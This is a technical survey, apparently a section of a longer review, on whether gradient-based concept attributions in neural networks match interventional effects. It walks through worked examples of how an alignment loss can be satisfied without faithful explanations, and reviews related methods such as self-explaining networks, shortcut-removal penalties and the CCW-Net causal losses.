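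This head is one of many for which J_j equals δ_j at every input and step size. The output of any such head must be a straight line in each concept when the others stay fixed, but it may contain any products of different concepts. Such functions can reproduce any rule for combining yes-or-no concepts. One way to do this is for the head's output at c to be the rule's average output when each concept j is independently present with probability c_j. This head matches the rule exactly when every concept value is 0 or 1, and its gradients equal its removal effects everywhere. For the bird model's 112 attributes, a head could give an arbitrary output to each of the 2¹¹² combinations and still have an alignment loss of zero.

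Applied to the sigmoid example, the construction gives

p = 0.047 + 0.905c₁ + 0.905c₂ − 0.858c₁c₂

At (1, 1), the new head's gradient for c₁ is 0.905 − 0.858 = 0.047, which matches the effect. The sigmoid head's gradient was 0.0007. Both heads give the same probability for all four combinations of present and absent concepts. The gradient is now a better estimate of the effect, but the model's rule for combining the concepts hasn't changed.

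A designer could also penalise interactions by removing groups of concepts and comparing the total effect with the sum of their gradients. With 30 active concepts there are 435 pairs, before counting larger groups, so the training code would have to sample groups. Zhang and Wang face a similar problem in language models, where measuring the mixed terms for n components takes on the order of n² curvature computations. The penalty would also conflict with the task loss wherever the right answer depends on a combination of concepts. For example, no additive head can compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present.

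Without such a penalty, the scores support claims about removing one concept at a time. Zhang and colleagues give a similar caution about their own estimates for language models. They write that accurate effects for individual components do not imply that a circuit, a set of components thought to produce a behaviour, is faithful when researchers intervene on the whole circuit at once.

### Raising the score through the logits

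A classifier with several classes can lower the alignment loss without changing its predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function g of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, but leaves the probabilities and the task loss unchanged. This holds for any g, and they conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

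The same freedom can inflate an alignment score. Add α(c₁ + c₂) to every class logit. Each gradient and each removal effect then grows by α:

| α | J | δ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 1.5) | (1.0, 1.2) | 0.846 |
| 1 | (1.2, 2.5) | (2.0, 2.2) | 0.958 |
| 10 | (10.2, 11.5) | (11.0, 11.2) | 0.999 |

At α = 10 the alignment loss is almost zero because both vectors are mostly the shared part (10, 10), which does not affect the prediction. A user would see two concepts that each raise the logit by about 11 and could easily conclude that both are decisive.

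Gradient descent would move in this direction from the start, since at α = 0 the cosine rises by about 0.26 per unit of α. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, show that the task loss does not oppose this, because its derivative with respect to a term shared by all logits is exactly zero. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would oppose it somewhat. How far a real training run would go depends on the balance between the gain in cosine and the weight decay penalty.

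Lerma and Lucas also show how much a shared term can distort an explanation. They took VGG19, an image classifier, summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. The predictions and the heat maps based on probability gradients stayed the same, but heat maps based on logit gradients now highlighted the top left corner, whether the class being explained was soccer ball, maze or dog. They added the term by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce it. Their earlier paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), raises the possibility that two ordinary training runs could end with the same outputs and very different logit gradients.

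Adding the linear term in the table doesn't change the squared error, because J − δ stays at (−0.8, 0.3) for every α. Adding a nonlinear term can change it. If we subtract the logit that the explanation uses from all the logits, and then add w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ to all of them, the probabilities stay the same but the chosen logit becomes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂. J and δ then both equal (w₁, w₂), so they agree perfectly even though the weights, and therefore the explanation, are arbitrary. This works for only one class at a time, because the other logits still differ nonlinearly from the chosen one.

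This is easy to repair by computing both J and δ from a quantity that a shared term cannot change, such as a centred logit (the logit minus the average of all the logits), the margin between two classes, or a probability. Two networks with identical probabilities then have identical alignment losses, so any change that improves the alignment must also change the predictions, which the task loss can penalise. A yes-or-no classifier with a single logit and a sigmoid needs no repair, because its logit is already the margin between the two answers. Probabilities still have the drawback that they saturate, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that training noise can easily dominate the gradients of the task loss on confident predictions.

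Switching from gradients to interventions does not help if the intervention's effect is still measured on a single logit. Many tests of heat maps delete pixels and record the change in the logit, which is also affected by any term shared by all the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy.

They ran such a test on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Some networks had an extra training term, score matching, that treats the logits as a model of what images of each class look like and fits that model to the data. The test set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the average pixel value and measured how well accuracy held up. Gradients from the score-matched network did better than those from the ordinary one, although the score-matched network was about six percentage points less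 accurate (72.2% against 78.0%). Its gradients also identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. An explanation can therefore score well on a deletion test because it tracks which pixels matter in the data, even if it comes from a different model.

### Ripples

Using margins or probabilities removes the shared term, but gradients can still change a great deal while outputs barely change. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding ε sin(mx) to the loss as a function of the input. This changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the gradient with respect to each input by up to mε, which grows without limit as m increases.

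A wave of this kind can bring J into line with δ. To the output of the four-concept example, add

0.8 sin(200πc₁)/(200π) − 0.3 sin(200πc₂)/(200π)

Both sines are zero when the concepts are 0 or 1, so the original output and every removal effect are unchanged. Between those values the output changes by less than 0.002. But the slopes at (1, 1) change by 0.8 and −0.3, which takes J from (0.2, 1.5) to (1.0, 1.2), equal to δ. The construction works for logits, margins and probabilities, and with either squared error or a cosine. If the two coefficients vary with the other concepts, it works at every combination of zeros and ones.

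The ripple does not change the removal effect because that effect averages the slope over the whole path, where the ups and downs cancel. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) makes the general point that methods based on finite changes to the input act as a low-pass filter compared with the gradient, damping the rapid variation that a derivative amplifies.

A trained network is unlikely to contain this exact wave, because predicted concept values differ from photograph to photograph and shifting c₁ from 1 to 0.995 changes the wave's slope from 1.0 to about −0.6. A bend close to c = 1 is more plausible, especially if the concept predictor pushes most active concepts to nearly the same value. Adding a little noise to the concept values before computing J should make the optimiser less likely to settle on either solution, since the slope would then have to be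 right over a small region. Deep networks can also have irregular gradients without any alignment loss. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) cites "gradient shattering", an instability of gradients in deep networks, as a reason not to rely on the raw gradient to predict the effects of interventions, and uses a modified backward pass instead.

### A cheaper estimate of the same effect

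Someone who wants J only as an estimate of δ can reply that the ripple does no harm. Training raised the gradient from 0.2 to 1.0, which matches the effect of removing the concept. In the interaction example, both gradients also correctly give the effect of a single removal. On this view, the loss is meant only to let one backward pass replace many interventions, not to make the model simpler.

The reply is sound, but it does not resolve the problem of the shared logit term, where J and δ agree on a number that does not affect the prediction. Accepting it also means no longer reading the gradient as the effect of a small change. Suppose the head in the ripple example is quadratic in the first concept. Lowering that concept from 1 to 0.9 reduces the output by 0.028, with or without the ripple. The original gradient predicts a reduction of 0.020, while the gradient after alignment predicts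 0.100. Training has made the gradient match the effect of removing the concept completely but left it less accurate for small changes, so a radiologist who asks what would happen if a finding were slightly less certain gets a worse answer than before.

An estimator also has to work on inputs outside the training set. The Taylor argument doesn't ensure this, because a low average loss on the training data doesn't bound the error on a new photograph. Such a bound would be useful even if the estimates rank some concepts in the wrong order. If every estimate is within η of the true effect, the concept with the largest estimate has a true effect at most 2η below the largest true effect. *Tangent Schrödinger Bridge Matching* proves a related guarantee for choosing among interventions, which also depends on a bound that covers every option.

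Minimising the loss can make gradients a more accurate summary of the effects of removing concepts one at a time. How useful this is depends on how inaccurate the gradients were to begin with.

### How well ordinary gradients predict interventions

Most of the recent measurements come from language models that were not trained to make gradient-based and interventional effects match. Researchers replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its value on a contrasting prompt, then compare the resulting change in the output with the gradient estimate.

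Zhang and Wang did so for 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error of the estimates by the range of true effects. The resulting error was 15–22% when the task was to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, 7–44% when it was to produce a number larger than a given one, and 42–69% when it was to recall a fact. Larger models were not necessarily better. On factual recall, the error was 52% for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 61% for one with 9 billion.

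The estimates also ranked effects imperfectly, with a rank correlation to the true effects (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) between 0.35 and 0.72. One attention head in GPT-2 was seventh by true effect but twenty-seventh by gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

Agreement between gradient-based and interventional effects can differ greatly across models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

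Some of the results are more favourable to gradients:

- *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) swaps a language model's entire hidden state at one position. There a first-order estimate, with gradients from the midpoint of the change, comes close to the measured effect. One likely reason is that 90% of the effect remains when the researchers freeze the attention weights, which are a known source of saturation.
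- *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) switches off single features learned by sparse autoencoders. Gradient estimates get the sign of the effect right far more often than estimates based on probes.
- In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, the researchers pushed the activations of four language models along 64 random directions at 14 strengths. A prediction from the Jacobian at the starting point closely tracked how far the output distribution moved.

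The random-direction result is less reassuring for concept explanations than it looks. Predicted movement grows with the square of the strength, and strengths ran from 0.3 to 128, so the predictions for a single direction span a factor of about 180,000. Predictions can match closely over that range and still have sizeable errors at any one strength. The match also covers only the overall size of the change, whereas a concept explanation needs the effect on a particular answer, with the right sign.

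Gradients are better at showing whether an output depends on a variable at all. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) study networks that forecast several time series at once. They prove that, under standard assumptions, a past value directly influences a later one exactly when a certain squared gradient, averaged over the data, is above zero. Averaging helps because a variable that matters will have a nonzero slope somewhere, even if the curve is flat at many points. But the theorem is about the process that generated the data, and it doesn't give the size of an intervention's effect on the network.

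None of these experiments used a concept bottleneck, so they don't show how large the gap will be in a particular concept head. They do suggest measuring the gap before adding a loss to close it, and that correcting the estimates may be an alternative. Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, and that the errors tended to occur in the same components and in the same direction from prompt to prompt. They could therefore measure the true effects on a few prompts and use the errors to correct the estimates on others. For average effects in factual recall, this removed 75–79% of the error in two models without retraining either. On another task it made the estimates for one of the models 52% worse, so the correction needs checking against fresh interventions, as an aligned gradient does.

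## Experiments that train the gradients

No published experiment appears to use the exact alignment loss, so the evidence on training gradients comes by analogy from related methods. Recent losses for concept models tend to work on interventions directly. Rountree and colleagues, for example, use an "alignment term" that is a weighted sum of four penalties, for necessity, sufficiency, independence and presence. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* penalizes harmful corrections and also trains the output to be right once all five concepts have their true values. The methods that do train gradients are older. Depending on the method, they train the gradient to equal coefficients that the model itself produces, effects that an expert knows beforehand, or zero.

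### Gradients matched to the model's own coefficients

The nearest relative of the alignment loss comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. Their classifier adds up concept values like a linear model, but a second network chooses the coefficients afresh for each input:

f(x) = Σ θ_i(x) h_i(x)

Here h_i(x) is the value of concept i and θ_i(x) is its coefficient, which the explanation reports as the concept's relevance. If nothing restrains the second network, a tiny change in the input can produce completely different coefficients, and the relevance then tells a user little about how the model behaves even close by. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want each coefficient to act as the derivative of the output with respect to its concept. They find this hard to enforce directly, so they move the comparison to the input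 and penalise

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

where J_h holds the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. The second term is the gradient that the model would have if its coefficients were constants.

By the product rule, the gradient of f is Σθ_i∇h_i + Σh_i∇θ_i. The penalty subtracts the first sum, so it measures the length of the vector Σh_i∇θ_i. This is zero when the coefficients don't change near the input. It is also zero when their changes cancel, for example when two concepts both have the value 1 and one coefficient rises exactly as fast as the other falls. A low penalty therefore makes stable coefficients likely but doesn't guarantee them.

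Setting a coefficient to zero is an intervention that removes its concept from the sum and lowers the output by θ_i h_i. For a concept with the value 1, the coefficient therefore equals the effect of removing the concept, and the loss pulls the model's gradient towards the one that these effects imply. But removal has this effect by construction, whatever the weight of the loss. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test faithfulness by correlating each concept's relevance with the drop in the predicted class's probability when the concept is removed this way. They compare the result with LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a finished model by querying it on altered inputs. On the logit, the drop would be θ_i h_i even in a network trained without the penalty, so the test is better evidence about the architecture than about training the gradient. It also doesn't show what would happen if the concept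 were missing from the picture, because the second network might then produce new coefficients for all the other concepts.

The penalty does make explanations more stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by searching for the nearby input that changes the coefficients most, relative to the change in the concepts. In one comparison, they take two people in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, whose records differ only in race. The explanations for the two predictions are more consistent when the network is trained with the penalty. On every dataset, their model's explanations were also much more stable than those from LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. A weak search does not explain the lead, because they searched for bad cases harder in their own model, using its gradients, than in LIME and SHAP, where slow computation limited the number of queries. Still, this score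 measures how far the coefficients move, which is nearly what the loss penalises.

The penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% with λ = 0 to 98.7% with λ = 1, the largest value tested. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, stability and accuracy traded off, although a gradient penalty often raised accuracy, probably by reducing overfitting. The MNIST figures are weaker evidence than they look because a separate convolutional network computes the concept values, and that network could classify digits well even if a strong penalty had made the coefficients nearly constant.

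*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) later found a gap in the loss, reporting altered inputs that leave the outputs unchanged but change the explanations significantly. The loss trains the coefficients to be steady relative to the concepts, but doesn't train the concepts to be steady relative to the input. When a small change to a picture makes the concept values jump, the explanation jumps too. The alignment loss has the same limitation, since J and δ both start from whatever concept values the predictor supplies.

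### Gradients matched to known effects

When the gradient and its target both come from the model, they can match each other and still be wrong about the world. In *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, Kancheti and colleagues instead take the target from an expert, who specifies how the output should respond to an input feature. The expert might specify that the output should only rise as the feature increases, or that a protected attribute should have no influence. The loss penalises the difference between the network's gradient and the slope of the specified response. In experiments on eleven datasets, most networks followed the expert's specification without losing accuracy.

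If the slopes match along the whole path, the effects of large changes match too. This works best for features such as blood pressure, where the training data covers many values across the range. A yes-or-no feature takes only the values 0 and 1, and by the Taylor argument, the slopes at those two points don't determine the size of the jump between them.

The gradient of an ordinary network also covers only part of what a feature does in the world. Socioeconomic status, for example, can influence income directly and through education. An intervention that holds education fixed measures the direct effect, and δ_j does the same for concepts. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, add the indirect part. In their synthetic dataset, W influences Z, both W and Z influence X, and the outcome is

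Y = X³ + log(Z²)

plus noise. W doesn't appear in this formula, so its direct effect is zero. But raising W from 0.5 to 1 raises Z from 0.25 to 0.5 and lowers X from −0.75 to −1.5 (ignoring noise), which takes Y from about −3.2 to −4.8. A network that has learned Y perfectly from W, Z and X would give W a gradient of zero and an interventional effect of zero, which is right as a direct effect but misses a total effect of −1.6.

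Their solution adds connections among the inputs instead of matching gradients. The connections follow a known causal graph, so the network can compute Z from W, and X from both W and Z. Each pass through the data has two phases. In the first, they freeze the new connections and train the rest of the network on the real inputs. In the second, they replace Z and X with the values that the new connections produce and train everything together, with a penalty on the squared difference between the produced and real values. Intervening on W then also changes Z and X.

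Reddy, who also worked on the earlier method, and colleagues compared the effects in each trained network with reference values that they calculated from the causal graphs and the data. This tests behaviour under intervention rather than the gradient. The numbers are average errors over the input features, so lower is better:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Gradients matched to priors | Connections among inputs |
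|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Car fuel economy | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Protein signalling | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.22 |

Matching gradients to priors brought the total effects closer to the reference on one of the four datasets and moved them further away on the protein data. This result is discouraging for gradient matching but not decisive, because the comparison favors methods that capture indirect effects and comes from the developers of such a method. Networks with added connections had the lowest error on all four datasets, but their lead on the lung cancer data is well within the run-to-run variation (0.54 ± 0.33). For the car data, the researchers built the causal graph themselves and checked its edges by asking GPT-3.5, so the "true" effects depend on a graph that may be wrong.

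The best evidence for the new connections comes from comparing two features in the synthetic data. With the connections, the error for W, which acts only through other features, fell from 0.08 to 0.04, while the error for X, which has only a direct effect, stayed at 0.10. This is what one would expect if the connections capture indirect effects and do nothing else.

The measured effects are also partly estimates. Averaging the output over every combination of the other inputs would take too long, so Reddy and colleagues run the network once at the inputs' average values under the intervention and add a correction based on curvature. In a faster version, they replace the curvature with the product of the Jacobian and its transpose. Together with a scheme for reusing stored statistics, this cut one calculation on flight-simulator data from 64.5 minutes to about a quarter of a second. But the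 correction in this version is never negative, so it has the wrong sign wherever the output levels off as it rises, as a sigmoid does near 1.

More fundamentally, a comparison with the world does not test faithfulness, because it cannot distinguish a network that has learned the world wrongly from one whose gradients match the expert's priors but whose responses to larger changes do not.

### Gradients trained to zero

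Better evidence that training a gradient can change behaviour comes from attempts to remove shortcuts. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2024), start with an image classifier that has learned to rely on something irrelevant, such as a timestamp that appears only on training photographs of one class. They find the direction h that represents the timestamp in a hidden layer, then fine-tune the classifier for ten epochs with an extra penalty on the output's derivative along that direction:

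L_RR = (∇ₐf(a) · h)²

where a stands for the layer's activations. They freeze the layers up to that point so that h keeps its meaning. The penalty needs only part of a backward pass, and it increased training time for one network by about 20%, against 73% for an older method that penalises gradients at the pixels.

With many classes, the penalty can cover all of them or just one. Penalising just one matters when a concept is a shortcut for that class but legitimate evidence for another. For example, a network should not use digits in the corner of a photograph to identify a tench (a fish), but similar features help it recognise a digital clock. When Dreyer and colleagues penalised only the tench output, the network's accuracy on classes such as digital clock stayed about the same, while two methods that alter the activations for every class lowered it.

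They tested the correction with three network designs on four datasets. In three of the datasets, they inserted the shortcut into every test image, an intervention that the penalty never used. For a network that estimates a child's bone age from hand x-rays, the shortcut was extra brightness. After the correction, accuracy on brightened images rose from 49.8% to 77.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 78.8%. In the fourth dataset the shortcut occurred naturally, so they tested on existing photographs of men in collars, whom the classifier was less likely to label as blond. Across all twelve combinations of network and dataset, accuracy on images with the shortcut rose by 9.8 to 27.9 percentage points. It was higher than with any competing method in eleven combinations and tied in the twelfth. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 points on average and by at most 5.5.

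The penalty therefore changed what the networks do, as well as their gradients. The gradient score is nevertheless a poor guide to how much behaviour changed, as the results for one network (EfficientNet-B0) with the timestamp show:

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, timestamp added | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.9% | 53.2% | 0.99 |
| Penalise pixel gradients | 73.9% | 59.1% | 0.66 |
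| Suppress the direction at test time | 74.1% | 54.6% | 0.21 |
| Add the direction during fine-tuning | 71.4% | 69.9% | 0.90 |
| Penalise the derivative along the direction | 73.9% | 70.8% | 0.56 |

After fine-tuning with the timestamp's direction added, the network classified images with a timestamp almost as well as the one whose derivative Dreyer and colleagues had penalised. Yet its TCAV score fell only from 0.99 to 0.90, whereas a score near 0.5 should mean that the timestamp pushes the output up about as often as down. This is possible because the score ignores the size of the derivatives, so judging the methods by the score alone would have meant dismissing one of the two that worked.

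The choice of the direction h also mattered. Dreyer and colleagues inserted the shortcut into images, recorded how the activations moved and took the cosine between that movement and h. In one network, the cosine for the average movement was below 0.6 when h was fitted with a linear classifier, as in standard TCAV, and above 0.9 when h was computed from the correlation between each activation and the concept label. At a cosine of 0.6, a movement of length 1 has a component of 0.6 along h and 0.8 at right angles to it, and the penalty doesn't cover the larger component. Corrections that used the correlation-based direction accordingly gave the highest accuracy on images with the shortcut. A gradient along a direction can predict the effect of an intervention only if the intervention moves the activations in that direction, so an alignment loss for concepts in a hidden layer would need the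 same check.

Zero is an unusually easy target. The training images include some with the timestamp and some without, so the penalty flattens the output at both ends of the change, and a function that stays flat along the whole path has both a gradient and an interventional effect of zero. The alignment loss has to match nonzero effects, ideally without changing them. Dreyer and colleagues wanted to change their classifiers, but their result also shows that a gradient penalty can change the behaviour it is meant to help explain, which is a problem when the goal is explanation.

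### When a constraint blocks corrections

Removing a network's sensitivity to a concept helps if the concept is a shortcut. *Measuring What Matters* examines the case where the concept is relevant but hard to see. It uses pictures of two types of fictional robot that differ in body parts such as feet and heads. The researchers wrote the rule that decides a robot's type, so they know how much weight each concept should have.

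One of the concepts is whether the robot has knees. Its true weight is negative, but knees appear on both types of robot, and the network's knee detector does no better than chance. A practitioner could therefore plausibly require the weight to be zero or positive, much as a doctor might insist that a symptom never count against a diagnosis. Under this constraint, training set the weight to exactly zero.

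The usual checks would not reveal the mistake. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. On test images without concept corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one because it no longer used a detector that did no better than chance. But when a user corrected every concept by hand, the unconstrained model gained about 8 percentage points and the constrained one only 1 to 2, making the unconstrained model the more accurate of the two. Knees are the concept that most often needs correcting, but the constrained model gives them a weight of zero, so correcting them can't change its output.

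An alignment loss would not have revealed the mistake either, because it is already zero when the head is linear and effects are measured on the logit. The constrained model's explanation is correct, since knees have no influence on its output, but the constraint removed much of what makes a bottleneck useful.

An alignment loss based on squared error restricts the head by penalising curvature, though it doesn't push weights to zero. This restriction may lead to concept leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns, citing earlier work, that a head unsuited to the task can cause such leakage. When the head is too limited to compute the right answer from the concepts, training can push the missing information into the concept values instead. Correcting those values then overwrites this information along with the error, so predictions can get worse as people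 supply the right concepts. Blocking the alignment loss from updating the concept predictor would not fully prevent this, because the task loss could still train the predictor to compensate for what the head can no longer do.

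## Experiments that train or build in the interventional effects

A training loss can use interventions directly, without a gradient term. The training code edits a concept, reruns the rest of the network and penalises the output if it doesn't respond as intended. Methods differ in the intended response, which may be no change, the right answer, the answer another network gives to a rewritten text, or a large change.

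Rountree and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a concept's effect should be. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) sits on top of an existing, frozen network. A small encoder turns the frozen network's last hidden layer into one vector per concept, and a new head computes the output from those vectors alone.

### Four penalties on a concept's effect

The necessity loss penalises any change in the output when the training code inserts an absent concept. The other three losses start with every concept vector set to zero.

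For sufficiency, the code switches on each active concept by itself, records how far the output moves and adds up these separate effects. Together with the output at zero, they should give the correct output. The independence loss compares the same kind of sum, taken over all the concepts, with the change from switching everything on at once:

L_ind = ‖[h(M) − h(0)] − Σ_j [h(M_j alone) − h(0)]‖²

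h is the head and M is the full set of concept vectors. Sufficiency and independence constrain only sums, so one active concept could produce the total effect alone. The presence loss therefore requires each active concept to have at least an equal share of the total effect, which is half when two concepts are active.

The independence loss penalises the interactions that an alignment loss cannot detect. The earlier head, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, has an alignment loss of zero when both are present. Adding either concept alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but adding both leaves it at 0, so the independence loss is (0 − 2)² = 4. For the saturated sigmoid head, the separate effects are 0.905 each and the joint effect is 0.953, so the loss is 0.74.

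None of the four losses involves removing one active concept while leaving another in place, the intervention that defines δ_j for an active concept. The independence loss covers this case indirectly when two concepts are active and the rest are at zero. The effect of removing a concept then equals its separate effect plus the interaction, so the removal effect and the separate effect are equal once the interaction is zero. Like any penalty on interactions, this loss conflicts with tasks that depend on combinations of concepts. Rountree and colleagues weight each of the four losses at 0.1 and the task loss at 1.

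### A separate estimator

Rountree and colleagues evaluate CCW-Net with an estimator that uses neither the zero state nor the generative model behind the necessity loss, because testing a network with the losses that trained it would prove little. In their main task, aircraft control, a chase aircraft follows a lead aircraft. The chase aircraft points its nose either ahead of the lead aircraft ("lead pursuit") or behind it ("lag pursuit"), and either climbs or dives, so two of the four concepts are always active.

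To study the change from climbing to diving during lead pursuit, the estimator works as follows:

1. For a given test input, it draws similar flight states from two groups, one labelled "lead pursuit, climb" and the other "lead pursuit, dive".
2. It fills the concept slots with vectors from the first group and runs the head.
3. It replaces the vectors with ones from the second group, slot by slot, and records how far each replacement moves the output. The climb and dive slots switch together, so that no mixture has a combination of labels that never occurs.
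4. It averages over many similar states and over every order of replacement, which makes each result a Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint effect among its contributors.

The headline score is the share of the effect that active concepts carry. On the aircraft task, the estimator scores a slot only in comparisons that leave the slot's own label unchanged. In the example, it measures how far the active "lead pursuit" vector and the inactive "lag pursuit" vector each move the output when the aircraft dives instead of climbing. A score of 94.5% therefore means that active concepts account for 94.5% of the movement that comes from slots whose labels stayed the same, not that 94.5% of the difference between climbing and diving passes through the climb and dive slots.

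This is a good test of whether absent concepts influence the output, but it is poor at detecting concept leakage, because a "lead pursuit" vector that also encoded climbing and diving would count towards the active share. Rountree and colleagues want an active vector's direction to vary with how the concept applies in context, but the score cannot distinguish this variation from leakage.

In the driving task, CarRacing, only one of the three concepts is active at a time. The active label changes in every comparison, so the estimator uses the effect of the swapped pair instead. Percentages from the two tasks are therefore not comparable.

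### How much the architecture explains

The main comparison is with CW-Net, an earlier wrapper that represents each concept by a single number and has no causal losses. Rountree and colleagues also added their losses to CW-Net. The table gives the share of the effect that active concepts carry, averaged over ten training runs with 95% intervals, and the mean squared error of the control commands.

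| Network | Aircraft: active share | Aircraft: error | CarRacing: active share | CarRacing: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net | 50.0 ± 6.2% | 0.122 | 33.1 ± 1.6% | 0.0015 |
| CW-Net with the losses | 51.7 ± 2.3% | 0.233 | 37.2 ± 6.7% | 0.0276 |
| CCW-Net without the losses | 88.1 ± 4.3% | 0.124 | 87.5 ± 4.9% | 0.0419 |
| CCW-Net with the losses | 94.5 ± 2.2% | 0.125 | 89.8 ± 2.5% | 0.0419 |

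CW-Net scores 50% with two of four concepts active and 33% with one of three, the same as an even spread over all concepts would give. Its concept predictions are still about as accurate as CCW-Net's on CarRacing and only a few points worse on aircraft control. The architecture change accounts for 38 of the 44.5 percentage points in the score gap between CW-Net and the full CCW-Net on aircraft control, and for 54 of 57 on CarRacing.

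The architecture helps because absent concepts have vectors of nearly zero length, and the head has no bias terms that could turn a zero vector into a contribution. A zeroed concept still has some influence because the head weights concepts by attention, and a zero vector keeps a positive weight. Zeroing one concept therefore rescales the weights of all the others by a common factor.

On aircraft control, the intervals with and without the losses overlap slightly (92.3–96.7% and 83.8–92.4%), but if the runs are independent, the 6.4-point gain is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.3-point gain on CarRacing is no larger than its standard error and could easily be noise.

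The losses seem to help only when each concept is represented by several numbers. When Rountree and colleagues used 16 numbers per concept in CarRacing instead of one, the losses raised the active share from 63.5 ± 9.0% to 75.3 ± 3.8%. On the aircraft task, with one number per concept, the losses made little difference (70.8% without them and 69.9% with them).

The CarRacing model in the table, which uses one number per concept, has a higher active share than the best 16-number version but about 17 times its error, which the headline figures don't show. A single number can express that the road turns left but can carry little information about how sharply. Rountree and colleagues inspected the driving of CCW-Net and CW-Net and found that both completed the task, so the larger error may matter little in this game, though it would matter more in a task that needs precise control.

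The bird results come entirely from the architecture, because no network in those experiments was trained with the causal losses. The test sets each concept to absent in turn and measures the change in output. Active concepts accounted for 91.3% of the effect in CCW-Net and 41.6% in a concept bottleneck model. Setting a concept to absent has no effect if the network already represents it as absent, even if inserting it would completely change the prediction, so the score provides little information about inserted concepts.

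The 41.6% is also less bad than it looks, because only about 7 of the 112 attributes are active in a typical photograph, and spreading the effect evenly over all attributes would give those 7 only 6%. The bottleneck model's remaining 58.4% is divided among about 105 absent concepts, so an active concept has on average about 11 times the effect of an absent one.

The comparison also does not fully isolate the architecture, because Rountree and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 1 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the bottleneck model. The two weights may apply to losses of different scales, but a weaker concept loss could leave the bottleneck's values for absent concepts further from zero. CCW-Net's concept accuracy of 99.6% is probably inflated, because its frozen network had trained on about 80% of the test photographs.

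### Wrong labels and a useless concept

Errors in the concept labels can reduce CCW-Net's active share while barely changing its concept accuracy. Rountree and colleagues added errors to 10% of the concept labels for the aircraft task, using a wider encoder than in the main comparison. The active share fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy on lead and lag pursuit fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. The network also flew as well as before, so neither of the usual checks, concept accuracy and task performance, would have revealed the problem. With errors in 20% of the labels, the active share fell to 66.1%.

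The lengths of the vectors are a likely reason. If one label in ten is flipped, the best prediction for an absent concept rises from 0 to about 0.1. This is still well below the threshold for "present", so accuracy hardly changes, but the vector now has some length and the head can use information from it. The necessity and sufficiency losses also rely on the labels, so with noise they sometimes suppress a concept that should matter or credit one that shouldn't. The losses may still help under noise. With the narrower encoder, the active share was 70.4 ± 5.5% with them and 59.6 ± 12.2% without, although the intervals are wide.

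Missing labels do much less harm than wrong ones. When only 10% of the aircraft data had concept labels, the active share was 93.3 ± 5.1%.

The most convincing evidence for the losses comes from a placebo, an extra concept that should be irrelevant to the task. Without the losses, the placebo slot carried 98.2% of the measured effect. The network used it as a spare channel, with no loss of concept accuracy and a slightly lower task error. With the losses, the placebo's share fell to 28.2%, still above the 20% it would have if the effect were spread evenly over five slots. A user of that network would therefore see an irrelevant concept appear to explain over a quarter of its behaviour.

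The results show less clearly which of the four losses matter. On aircraft control with the wider encoder, the share was 89.2% with none of them, between 91.9% and 93.8% with any one alone, 98.0% with all but presence, and 97.3% with all four. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs. On CarRacing, the independence loss alone barely changed the share (63.9% against 63.5%), as expected when only one concept is active and there is little to add up. The necessity loss alone did as well as all four together.

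Rountree and colleagues also computed a standard disentanglement score, which measures whether each part of a representation encodes a single factor. On the aircraft task, both CW-Net and CCW-Net scored close to the maximum of 1. A representation can separate concepts well even when the head uses the wrong ones.

### Interventions matched to rewritten text

CCW-Net's losses require absent concepts to have no effect and the effects of active concepts to add up. Neither requirement connects an edit inside the network to what would happen if the input changed. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) makes this connection using pairs of texts.

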